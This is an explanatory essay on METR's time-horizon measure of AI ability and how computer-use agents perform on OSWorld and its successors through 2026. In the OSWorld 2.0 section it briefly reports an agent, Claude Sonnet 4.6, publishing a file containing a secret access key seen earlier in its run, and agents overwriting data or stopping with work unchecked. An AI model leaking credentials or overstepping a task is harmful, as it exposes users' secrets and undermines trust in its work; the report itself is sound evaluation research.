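Percentages from different tests are hard to compare. If a model scores 40% on OSWorld and 80% on a mathematics contest, it may be worse at using computers, or the contest may be easier. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimated how long a task could take a person before a given model failed half the time. It called this length the model's 50% time horizon.

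The tasks ranged from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds, to projects that take many hours. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

As METR explained in January 2026, a model with a two-hour horizon can replace about two hours of human labour half the time, and a model that succeeds is usually much faster than a person. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, so it does not reflect how slow computer-use agents were in 2025.

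### The formula

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of $t$ multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$, which is about 1.8 when $\beta = 0.6$, roughly the average on METR's own tasks. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

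A time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Questions about longer videos were only somewhat harder for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its time horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR concluded that a time horizon could not describe performance on video.

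### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the scale to other kinds of work, with almost no new experiments. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It compared these with its own software tasks and Tesla's driver-assistance system.

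| Data | What it covers | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Timed professionals, plus some estimates |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | A METR researcher's usual times on similar puzzles |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | The same researcher's timed attempts |
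| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Estimates based on the three-hour exam |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Times noted by two experts per question |
| OSWorld | Computer use | The students' times |
| WebArena | Browser use | Published records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of the demonstrations |
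| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver interventions |

Some of these times are rough estimates. The researcher, Thomas Kwa, timed himself on 28 MATH questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on how long similar puzzles had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

When a benchmark reported results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR could estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. OSWorld's leaderboard gave only one percentage per agent. Many combinations of $h$ and $\beta$ produce the same percentage, so METR assumed $\beta$ was 0.6, as on its own tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the formula, given OSWorld's range of task lengths, predicted the agent's actual score.

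### A simplified example

A cruder version of this calculation assumes that every OSWorld task takes the median time, which was 112 seconds for the students Xie and colleagues timed. METR corrects for the students' failures by estimating the average total time people would spend until one of them completed the task. Dividing 112 seconds by the students' success rate, 0.7236, gives about 155 seconds.

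Rearranging the formula then gives the horizon for a score $p$:

$$h = 155 \text{ seconds} \times 2^{\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta}$$

GPT-4 scored 12% in the original paper, which gives an exponent of about −3.3 and a horizon of about 16 seconds (155 seconds halved a little more than three times). A score of 40%, roughly the best in spring 2025, gives about 97 seconds, and 72%, which matches the students, gives about 8 minutes.

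The example also shows why percentages can mislead. Operator's model scored 58.1% on WebArena's browser tasks and 38.1% on OSWorld, but WebArena's tasks are shorter. The same calculation, using the students' WebArena times, gives a horizon of about 59 seconds on WebArena, compared with 88 seconds on OSWorld.

### What METR found

On software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a range that can't be narrowed because METR's post gives the gap as about 50 times in one place and about 100 in another. The simplified example falls within this range, since o3's 110 minutes on software is 68 times as long as the 97 seconds for computer use.

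Computer-use horizons were nevertheless doubling about as fast as those in software and reasoning, which doubled every two to six months. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. That fits a factor of 50, which is between five and six doublings and takes a little under two years at four months per doubling. GPT-4 suggests a similar lag. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts its software horizon at about four minutes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so models passed 97 seconds on software at least two years before agents did on OSWorld.

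METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates varied a lot. The time horizon doubled about every three months on Mock AIME and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system.

A gap this large between domains should not be very surprising. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. That result would not have shown that those computers were close to doing a day's office work. The sceptics were right that a long horizon in one domain does not imply a long horizon in another.

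### A gap in level or a gap in speed?

METR found that time horizons were much shorter for computer use than for coding and mathematics at any given date, but it found no clear difference in how long they took to double.

If computer use trails software only in level, it reaches each milestone later by the same amount, but if it also improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Suppose that agents have a horizon of 97 seconds and need to reach eight hours, about a day's work, which takes a little over eight doublings. They get there in less than three years if the horizon doubles every four months, but need almost 14 years if it doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's did.

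The sceptics' argument against short AGI timelines is much stronger if computer use's lag kept growing than if it stayed at two years. If reasoning training had worked mainly where a program can check the answer, computer use should have fallen further behind coding and mathematics during 2024 and 2025. METR's estimates suggest that it roughly kept pace, which counts against the idea that agents were stuck while the other two fields advanced. This doesn't show that reasoning training was responsible, because better image understanding or higher step limits could have raised OSWorld scores over the same months.

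### How reliable is the estimate of speed?

The estimated speed depends heavily on the assumed slope, $\beta$. In the simplified example, the number of doublings between two scores is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the apparent progress. The table repeats the example with half and twice the slope METR assumed. The last column is based on the 13 months from April 2024 to May 2025, when the score rose from 12% to 40%.

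| Assumed β | Horizon at 12% | Horizon at 40% | Horizon at 72% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 seconds | 61 seconds | 23 minutes | 2.5 months |
| 0.6 | 16 seconds | 97 seconds | 8 minutes | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 50 seconds | 122 seconds | 4 minutes | 10 months |

The assumed slope hardly affects the estimated horizon for spring 2025, because at a score near 50% the horizon must be close to the length of a typical task. Agents therefore had horizons of one or two minutes, far below the software figure. But the estimated doubling time changes by a factor of four depending on the slope. If the true slope was 1.2, computer use was improving more slowly than any of the software and reasoning domains, as the sceptics claimed.

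METR tested its shortcut on its own software tasks, using only overall scores, and got horizons that were usually within 25% of the full calculation. This is weaker evidence for other benchmarks, because the slope the shortcut assumes, 0.6, is the average on those same tasks. On LiveCodeBench, where the slope is much steeper, the shortcut made progress look faster than it was. METR listed results for individual OSWorld tasks among the data it most wanted, since they would show how strongly difficulty depends on task length there.

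Later work gives little help in choosing a slope. METR (2026) found in March that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on its software tasks better than separate slopes did. That supports using one slope for every agent on a benchmark, but it doesn't show that OSWorld has the same slope as METR's tasks.

How steeply success falls with task length can differ greatly between kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge 41 models' output on thousands of text-based job tasks. Success rates were only about seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. On METR's scale that is a slope of about 0.08, well below the 0.25 at which METR considers the link with length too weak to use. Extending the curve to 50% success gives a horizon of about 100 hours for the pooled models, which mostly reflects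 how flat the curve is. The curve for computer use is probably steeper, since browser agents' success on live websites fell steeply on longer tasks, but it is unclear whether its slope is closer to 0.3 or 1.2.

### How reliable is the estimate of the level?

The gap in level, a factor of 40, is much too large for ordinary measurement errors to explain. Counting the runs that OSWorld's scripts wrongly marked as failures would raise the horizon in the simplified example only from 97 seconds to about 141. Software horizons are imprecise too. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes are large, but far smaller than the gap.

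Who is timed matters more. METR's professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, while OSWorld's students were new to the programs. Timing experienced users instead would presumably shorten the agents' horizons and widen the gap. The effect can be large. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

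The factor of 50 in time may also overstate the gap in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The gap between 97 seconds and 110 minutes includes the whole 2-to-30-minute range. This argument applies to computer use only if computer tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has tested.

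### METR's own cautions

METR warned that the result for any single benchmark was noisy, and that it was especially uncertain about OSWorld. Public leaderboards also mix agents with different harnesses.

More broadly, benchmarks are probably easier than real work. Their tasks have to be inexpensive to run and score, which also suits them to reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR couldn't tell whether this only makes horizons too long by a constant factor or also makes them appear to grow too fast. If it also exaggerates growth, the finding that no domain was slowing would be weaker evidence about office work than about benchmarks.

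METR also had almost no other domains with short horizons to compare with computer use, so it could not say whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up, stay equally far behind or stall. If the assumed slope was right, the comparison showed that computer use had kept pace for about a year, but it gave little basis for predicting what would happen next.

### The 40-to-100-fold figure in 2026

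The figure was still being quoted in late 2026, though it describes the agents of early 2025 and both sides of the comparison have changed since. METR repeated it in January 2026, citing the 2025 comparison and giving poor perception as one cause, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) quoted it in November. On software tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models had reached about a working week by November.

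OSWorld can no longer give a precise time horizon for computer use. At a score of 85%, the horizon in the simplified example is 19 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but 7 minutes if it is 1.2 and more than two hours if it is 0.3. METR ran into a similar limit with software, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A useful estimate for computer use needs longer tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

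## Why did agents fail whole tasks when they could do the single steps?

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks, because one mistake that it never repairs can spoil the result. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

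An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 30-step task 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the task 74% of the time. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents take fewer than 30 steps on the average OSWorld task but more than 250 on the tasks in that benchmark's successor. Over 318 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would succeed 4% of the time, and it would need about 99.8% to succeed half the time.

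| Success per step | 30-step task | 318-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | almost never | 14 steps |
| 98% | 55% | 0.2% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% | 138 steps |
| 99.8% | 94% | 53% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 steps |

The 99.5% row also applies to an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs half of those errors. The repairs alone would raise its success rate on the 318-step task from 4% to about 20%.

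The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the task length it completes with probability $s$ is $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. An agent that improves from 98% to 99% per step scores only slightly better on a short test, but it can handle tasks about twice as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. By the same reasoning, an agent that failed nearly every long task in 2025 might have needed only a small improvement per step. But the formula doesn't show how hard that improvement would be, so it can't establish that success was close.

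### Can models carry out a long plan?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could follow a long plan made for them. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, a version of Qwen3 answering without reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

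The models also became less accurate as they went on. The growing record of earlier turns was part of the problem, but the researchers suspected that the mistakes in it mattered too. They rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Larger models handled long records better but were still prone to self-conditioning.

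Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also helped models add up more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. Large models answering without reasoning could not handle more than six.

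Claude Sonnet 4's result shows that compounding errors can't be the main reason it failed short tasks on a screen. To add 432 numbers with 80% accuracy, a model has to get about 99.95% of the steps right. Yet Sonnet 4 completed only 42.2% of OSWorld tasks, which need a median of six actions. If every task needed exactly six, that score would imply that it got about 87% of actions right. The comparison is rough, since some tasks were faulty and agents often took unnecessary steps. But the difference is large enough to suggest that single steps on a screen were much less reliable than this section's heading implies, or that the agent often started with the wrong plan.

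### Ord's half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may need 20 for a job that takes another 60. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a person needs, as METR does. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of that time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is then

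$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. His model predicts that the time horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50% success. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that, across models, 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so reliability was somewhat worse than Ord's model predicts.

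Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much further. In Ord's model, the horizon for 90% success is a seventh of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% is a seventieth. The computer-use agents of spring 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 97 seconds, so they would have reached 90% only on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds. Ord did not know whether his model applied beyond METR's tasks, so the 15-second figure is only an illustration.

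METR prefers the logistic curve it uses to estimate time horizons, and notes that exam designers use the same kind of curve to relate a test-taker's ability to a question's difficulty. This approach treats a longer task as a harder question, while Ord treats it as one with more chances to fail. METR accepts that failures may multiply as Ord describes where task length strongly predicts difficulty. They probably don't for questions about videos, because a question about an hour-long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip.

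### Does the risk stay constant?

People did better on METR's longest tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of those. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

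In February 2026 Ord stopped assuming a constant risk of failure for AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the risk to change during a task. For every model, a falling risk fit the data best. The new curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, but its horizon for 99% success is a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, which much useful work requires.

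*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that an agent's risk of failure per minute could appear to fall with task length even if it were constant within every task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 160 minutes. Its average success rate is 73% on 10-minute tasks and 45% on 40-minute tasks, whereas a single constant risk that gave 73% at 10 minutes would give 28% at 40. The risk appears to fall because the harder tasks account for most of the early failures.

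Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed towards a rising risk, but this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer release, the result varies with how METR obtained its human completion times. A rising risk might mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or only that difficulty increases faster with task length for AI than for people.

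Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by generating the same kind of task at many lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did so in 10,664 runs. The formula $p^n$ fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain length and then fell sharply. A constant risk of failure at each step therefore seems a reasonable first approximation, though the kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. None of this work tested whether the same curves describe agents operating a screen.

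### Recovery, correlated errors and irreversible actions

Agents often recover from steps that go wrong, so the simple formula can badly underestimate them. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence. The Nvidia team divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, which the agent has to complete in order. People labelled every step in a set of sample runs, recording which subgoal it served and whether it made progress. The team then chose a language model whose judgments on completed subgoals matched the human ones 94% of the time and used it to grade new runs.

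Claude Opus 5 took an average of 76 steps per task, and 86.5% of the steps that the team could score made progress, which leaves about ten steps per task that didn't. It still completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks. Some of the ten steps may have been harmless checks, but most of the real mistakes must have been repairable. The $p$ in the formula is therefore the chance that a step does no lasting damage, which can be far higher than the share of steps that make progress.

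Recovering from mistakes also seems partly separate from carrying out a long chain of steps correctly. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that the two abilities were only partly correlated. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well despite managing only moderately long chains. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that failed. Agents still struggled without clear feedback, and an agent that can't tell that a step failed has no reason to repair it.

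Errors also tend to cluster, which makes the formula underestimate success. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on 30-step tasks would complete 74% of the tasks if its errors were random, but 99% if it failed every step of one task in a hundred and made no other errors. Opus 5's results show some of this clustering. It completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals, and compounding that rate over 9.2 subgoals predicts that it would finish about 24% of tasks, less than a third of the real figure. Since the subgoals come in order, an early failure can block all the later ones, so many of the missed subgoals belong to the same few tasks.

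Self-conditioning is a less helpful kind of correlation between errors, in which one error makes the next more likely. It would make long tasks harder than we would predict from an agent's early steps.

Agents can't recover from every mistake, because some actions are irreversible. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of its errors would complete a 318-step task 73% of the time. If ten of those steps can't be undone, such as sending an email or placing an order, the figure drops to about 66%. A reasoning model working on a mathematics problem rarely has this problem, since it can abandon a bad line of argument before giving its answer.

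### What agents got wrong in 2024

Misplaced clicks seem to have been the most common error in the early OSWorld runs. METR reports that Xie and colleagues, who created the benchmark, attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. They also found that agents working from plain screenshots generally did better at higher resolution.

Better clicking alone would not have fixed most of the failures. The best agent in the original paper read the accessibility tree, which includes the positions of items on the screen, and still failed almost 88% of the tasks. Pairing o3 with a separate model to locate items on the screen more than doubled its score in 2025, but the pair still failed about half the tasks. METR also doubted that misplaced clicks could explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the pages' code.

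Agents also failed because they didn't know the programs well enough. Xie and colleagues found that agents knew little about the special features of applications and sometimes lacked basic skills with windows. When the researchers shrank a program's window before the task began, agents could switch between windows but failed to enlarge the one they needed, which a person would do almost without thinking. An agent that lacks this knowledge is likely to fail in the same way every time, so trying again helps little.

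Agents also lost track of what they had already done. The standard harness showed a model only its three most recent observations and actions. In a test on about a tenth of the tasks, a longer history helped an agent whose screenshots had numbered tags, but not one given plain screenshots. Xie and colleagues suspected that the models of the time were worse at extracting context from images than from text. This weakness may be one reason agents repeated actions so often.

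### What the agents of 2026 still get wrong

The strongest agents now click fairly reliably. The table gives some results on OSWorld-Pro. Its three action columns show what share of each kind of step made progress.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Steps spent on a feasible subgoal that the agent never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
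| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 12.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 64.3 |

These rates reflect more than pointing accuracy, since an accurate click on the wrong button also makes no progress. They are also less certain than the completion figures, because the grading model's judgments matched people's much less often for progress than for completion.

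Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at dragging than Opus 4.7 but completed only one percentage point more of the tasks. It needed fewer steps, 67 per task instead of 99. Opus 4.7 had apparently found ways around most of its failed drags, so better pointer control mainly saved time.

Weaker models still make the kinds of errors that agents made in 2024. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with public weights, sometimes missed the button when it tried to close a window. It scores 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, which has longer tasks and less familiar programs. Its score fell to 10.1% on the tasks set in unusual versions of Linux, even though OSWorld's main tasks also use Linux. So a good score on OSWorld doesn't guarantee that a model can operate an unfamiliar screen.

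Even strong models can waste many steps. In one run that it eventually completed, Opus 5 spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the goal. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 40 steps on impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that did not exist, while Opus 5 gave up after about ten.

Vision is also still a weak point, even on questions that involve no clicking. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. This gives the sceptics some support, because it suggests that a model can't make up for poor vision by thinking longer. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that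 it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often vision causes errors in ordinary computer use.

### Average success and repeat reliability

The five best models could answer nearly every question on the same exam, but not consistently. They answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%.

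Two agents with the same average score can differ in reliability, depending on how their failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents both score 50% on a benchmark. One always completes the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. If a user needs four successes in a row on a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 50% chance of achieving them and the second about 6%. In general, if $p$ is an agent's chance of completing a given task, its score estimates the average of $p$, while its chance of $k$ successes in a row is the average of $p^k$. For $k > 1$, the second average is lower than the first unless every $p$ is 0 or 1, when the two are equal.

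METR's software data are closer to the first case. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been this consistent. Even so, another analysis that Zhao cites found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

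In its launch trial, Operator entered a shopping list in Todoist in all ten attempts but found a suitable townhouse in only three. At that rate, it would succeed at the townhouse search four times in a row less than 1% of the time. A user who can recognise a failure could still find a suitable one by running the agent repeatedly, but a user who has to trust the first answer would usually get the wrong result.

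## How do agents perform on computer work that takes hours?

By June 2026 the best models completed more than 80% of the short tasks in OSWorld, but only about a fifth of the tasks in its successor, OSWorld 2.0. The new benchmark has 108 longer tasks, such as applying for a visa, editing a video to match a reference and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (clicks, keyboard entries, commands and similar actions) per task.

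According to *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab's annotators devised about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work. Two people worked through each task to check that it was possible. The human completion times are rough because annotators gave ranges such as "2–5 hours". The lab built 31 websites, including a bank, a mail service and a team chat, so that every agent faces the same conditions. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent can ask a simulated user questions. This user is a language model given only certain facts.

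Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark has two measures. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, with some counting for more than others. If all checkpoints counted equally, an agent that met 26 of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 96% but a binary completion of zero.

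### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user wants to be reimbursed for the registration fee, flights and hotels after attending NeurIPS, an AI conference, and giving a talk at Stanford. The expenses policy is already open in a word processor. The agent has to find the receipts in the user's inbox and the charges in a bank account, then file the claim in a rather old-fashioned expenses system.

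The agent first looks up the account code for each kind of expense in the policy, then goes through the inbox. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights' rent, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and only the total belongs in the claim. At step 139, the agent opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249, it filters the bank account for travel and checks four charges against the receipts.

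The policy also requires supporting documents, so the agent writes a short Python script that assembles three of them from screenshots of the evidence. It enters five lines of expenses in the form, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

The expense claim earned a partial score of 0.76 because the agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well send the claim back, and the user would have to find the mistakes among dozens of correct entries. Under binary completion the task counts as a failure, and that is the better measure of whether someone could hand over the job without checking the result. The partial score is more useful for tracking whether agents are getting closer to completing such tasks.

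### Results at launch

The table gives launch results for five of the models XLANG Lab tested, each at its highest reasoning effort and limited to 500 steps. The first three could perform several actions per step.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
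| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

At these rates, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 in computing per finished task, and GPT-5.5 about $200. That is expensive for tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, and it excludes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

Giving the agents more steps helped only up to a point. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 13% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300, then gained less than one percentage point more at 500.

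Longer tasks were harder, but agents also failed most of the shorter ones. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and 17% of those that take between 90 and 137 minutes. It completed one of the 21 tasks in the next group and none of the 17 that take longer than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab also found that only 11% of the tasks that people do in under half an hour were easy for agents. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent working from screenshots may keep clicking where the close button used to be.

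### Why agents left tasks unfinished

Agents often failed because they missed information. In one task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form according to a manager's rules. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager posts an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message and work out which of its earlier entries are now wrong. Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

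Agents also forgot instructions they had read at the start, such as a required file format, and often guessed when they should have asked. In one visa task, the applicant needs $18,000 but the bank certificate provided is for $12,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. It then questioned the replacement, which had the same account number and dates as the original. Weaker models submitted the application without the missing evidence.

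Many agents stopped too early. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the runs of four models, and people checked the labels. Between 75% and 83% of each model's runs ended with important work undone or the result insufficiently checked. Step or time limits seriously constrained only 1% of GPT-5.5's own runs, which explains why a higher limit didn't help it. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing mistakes.

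XLANG Lab concludes that the failures were not about basic control of the GUI, which seems a little too strong given its own labels. Opus 4.7 misread or missed something on the screen in 46% of its runs, and MiniMax M3 did so in 61%. GPT-5.5 did so in only 20%, but it worked mostly through code and files, so it had fewer chances to misread anything. The labels don't show that these errors caused the failures, and agents can recover from many of them. Still, agents were having trouble with the screen in June 2026, even if keeping track of the job had become the larger problem.

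Some failures may have been due to problems with the benchmark. The labels suggest a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded result in about 40% of runs by the three stronger models. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 lost its remaining credit because of a problem in the scoring script. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee good work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got one for a machine-learning project after publishing a file that contained a secret access key it had seen earlier in the run. A separate safety check caught the leak, but these checks don't affect the score.

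### Scores since June

Scores have risen a lot since the launch, though the published results come from several versions of the test. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading in August, and OpenAI uses a subset that works without an internet connection. Anthropic made further changes to the tasks and grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. In the table below, the figures for Anthropic's September tests come from the software company Vellum.

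| Model | Reported by | Version | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August, modified | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August, modified | 39.6% | 75.4% |
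| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI | August, offline | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | OSWorld 2.1, offline | – | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | OSWorld 2.1, offline | – | 89.3% |

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort with several actions per step, and they differ by 13 points in binary completion. They come from two series of runs, which the leaderboard lists without labels to distinguish them. Each series covers every effort level from low to maximum. Steel.dev attributes the lower result to Snorkel AI's own test. The higher series may use the August version of the benchmark, since Opus 5 also scored high in Anthropic's tests on that version.

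Missing tasks may account for some of the difference. A single run on 108 tasks can't produce a score of 44.33%, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. But 43 out of 97 rounds to 44.33%. If the other eleven tasks had no valid result, counting them as failures would lower the score to about 40%, close to Anthropic's 39.6%, but would still leave a gap of more than eight points. For now, the safest conclusion is that Opus 5 completes roughly 30% to 45% of the tasks.

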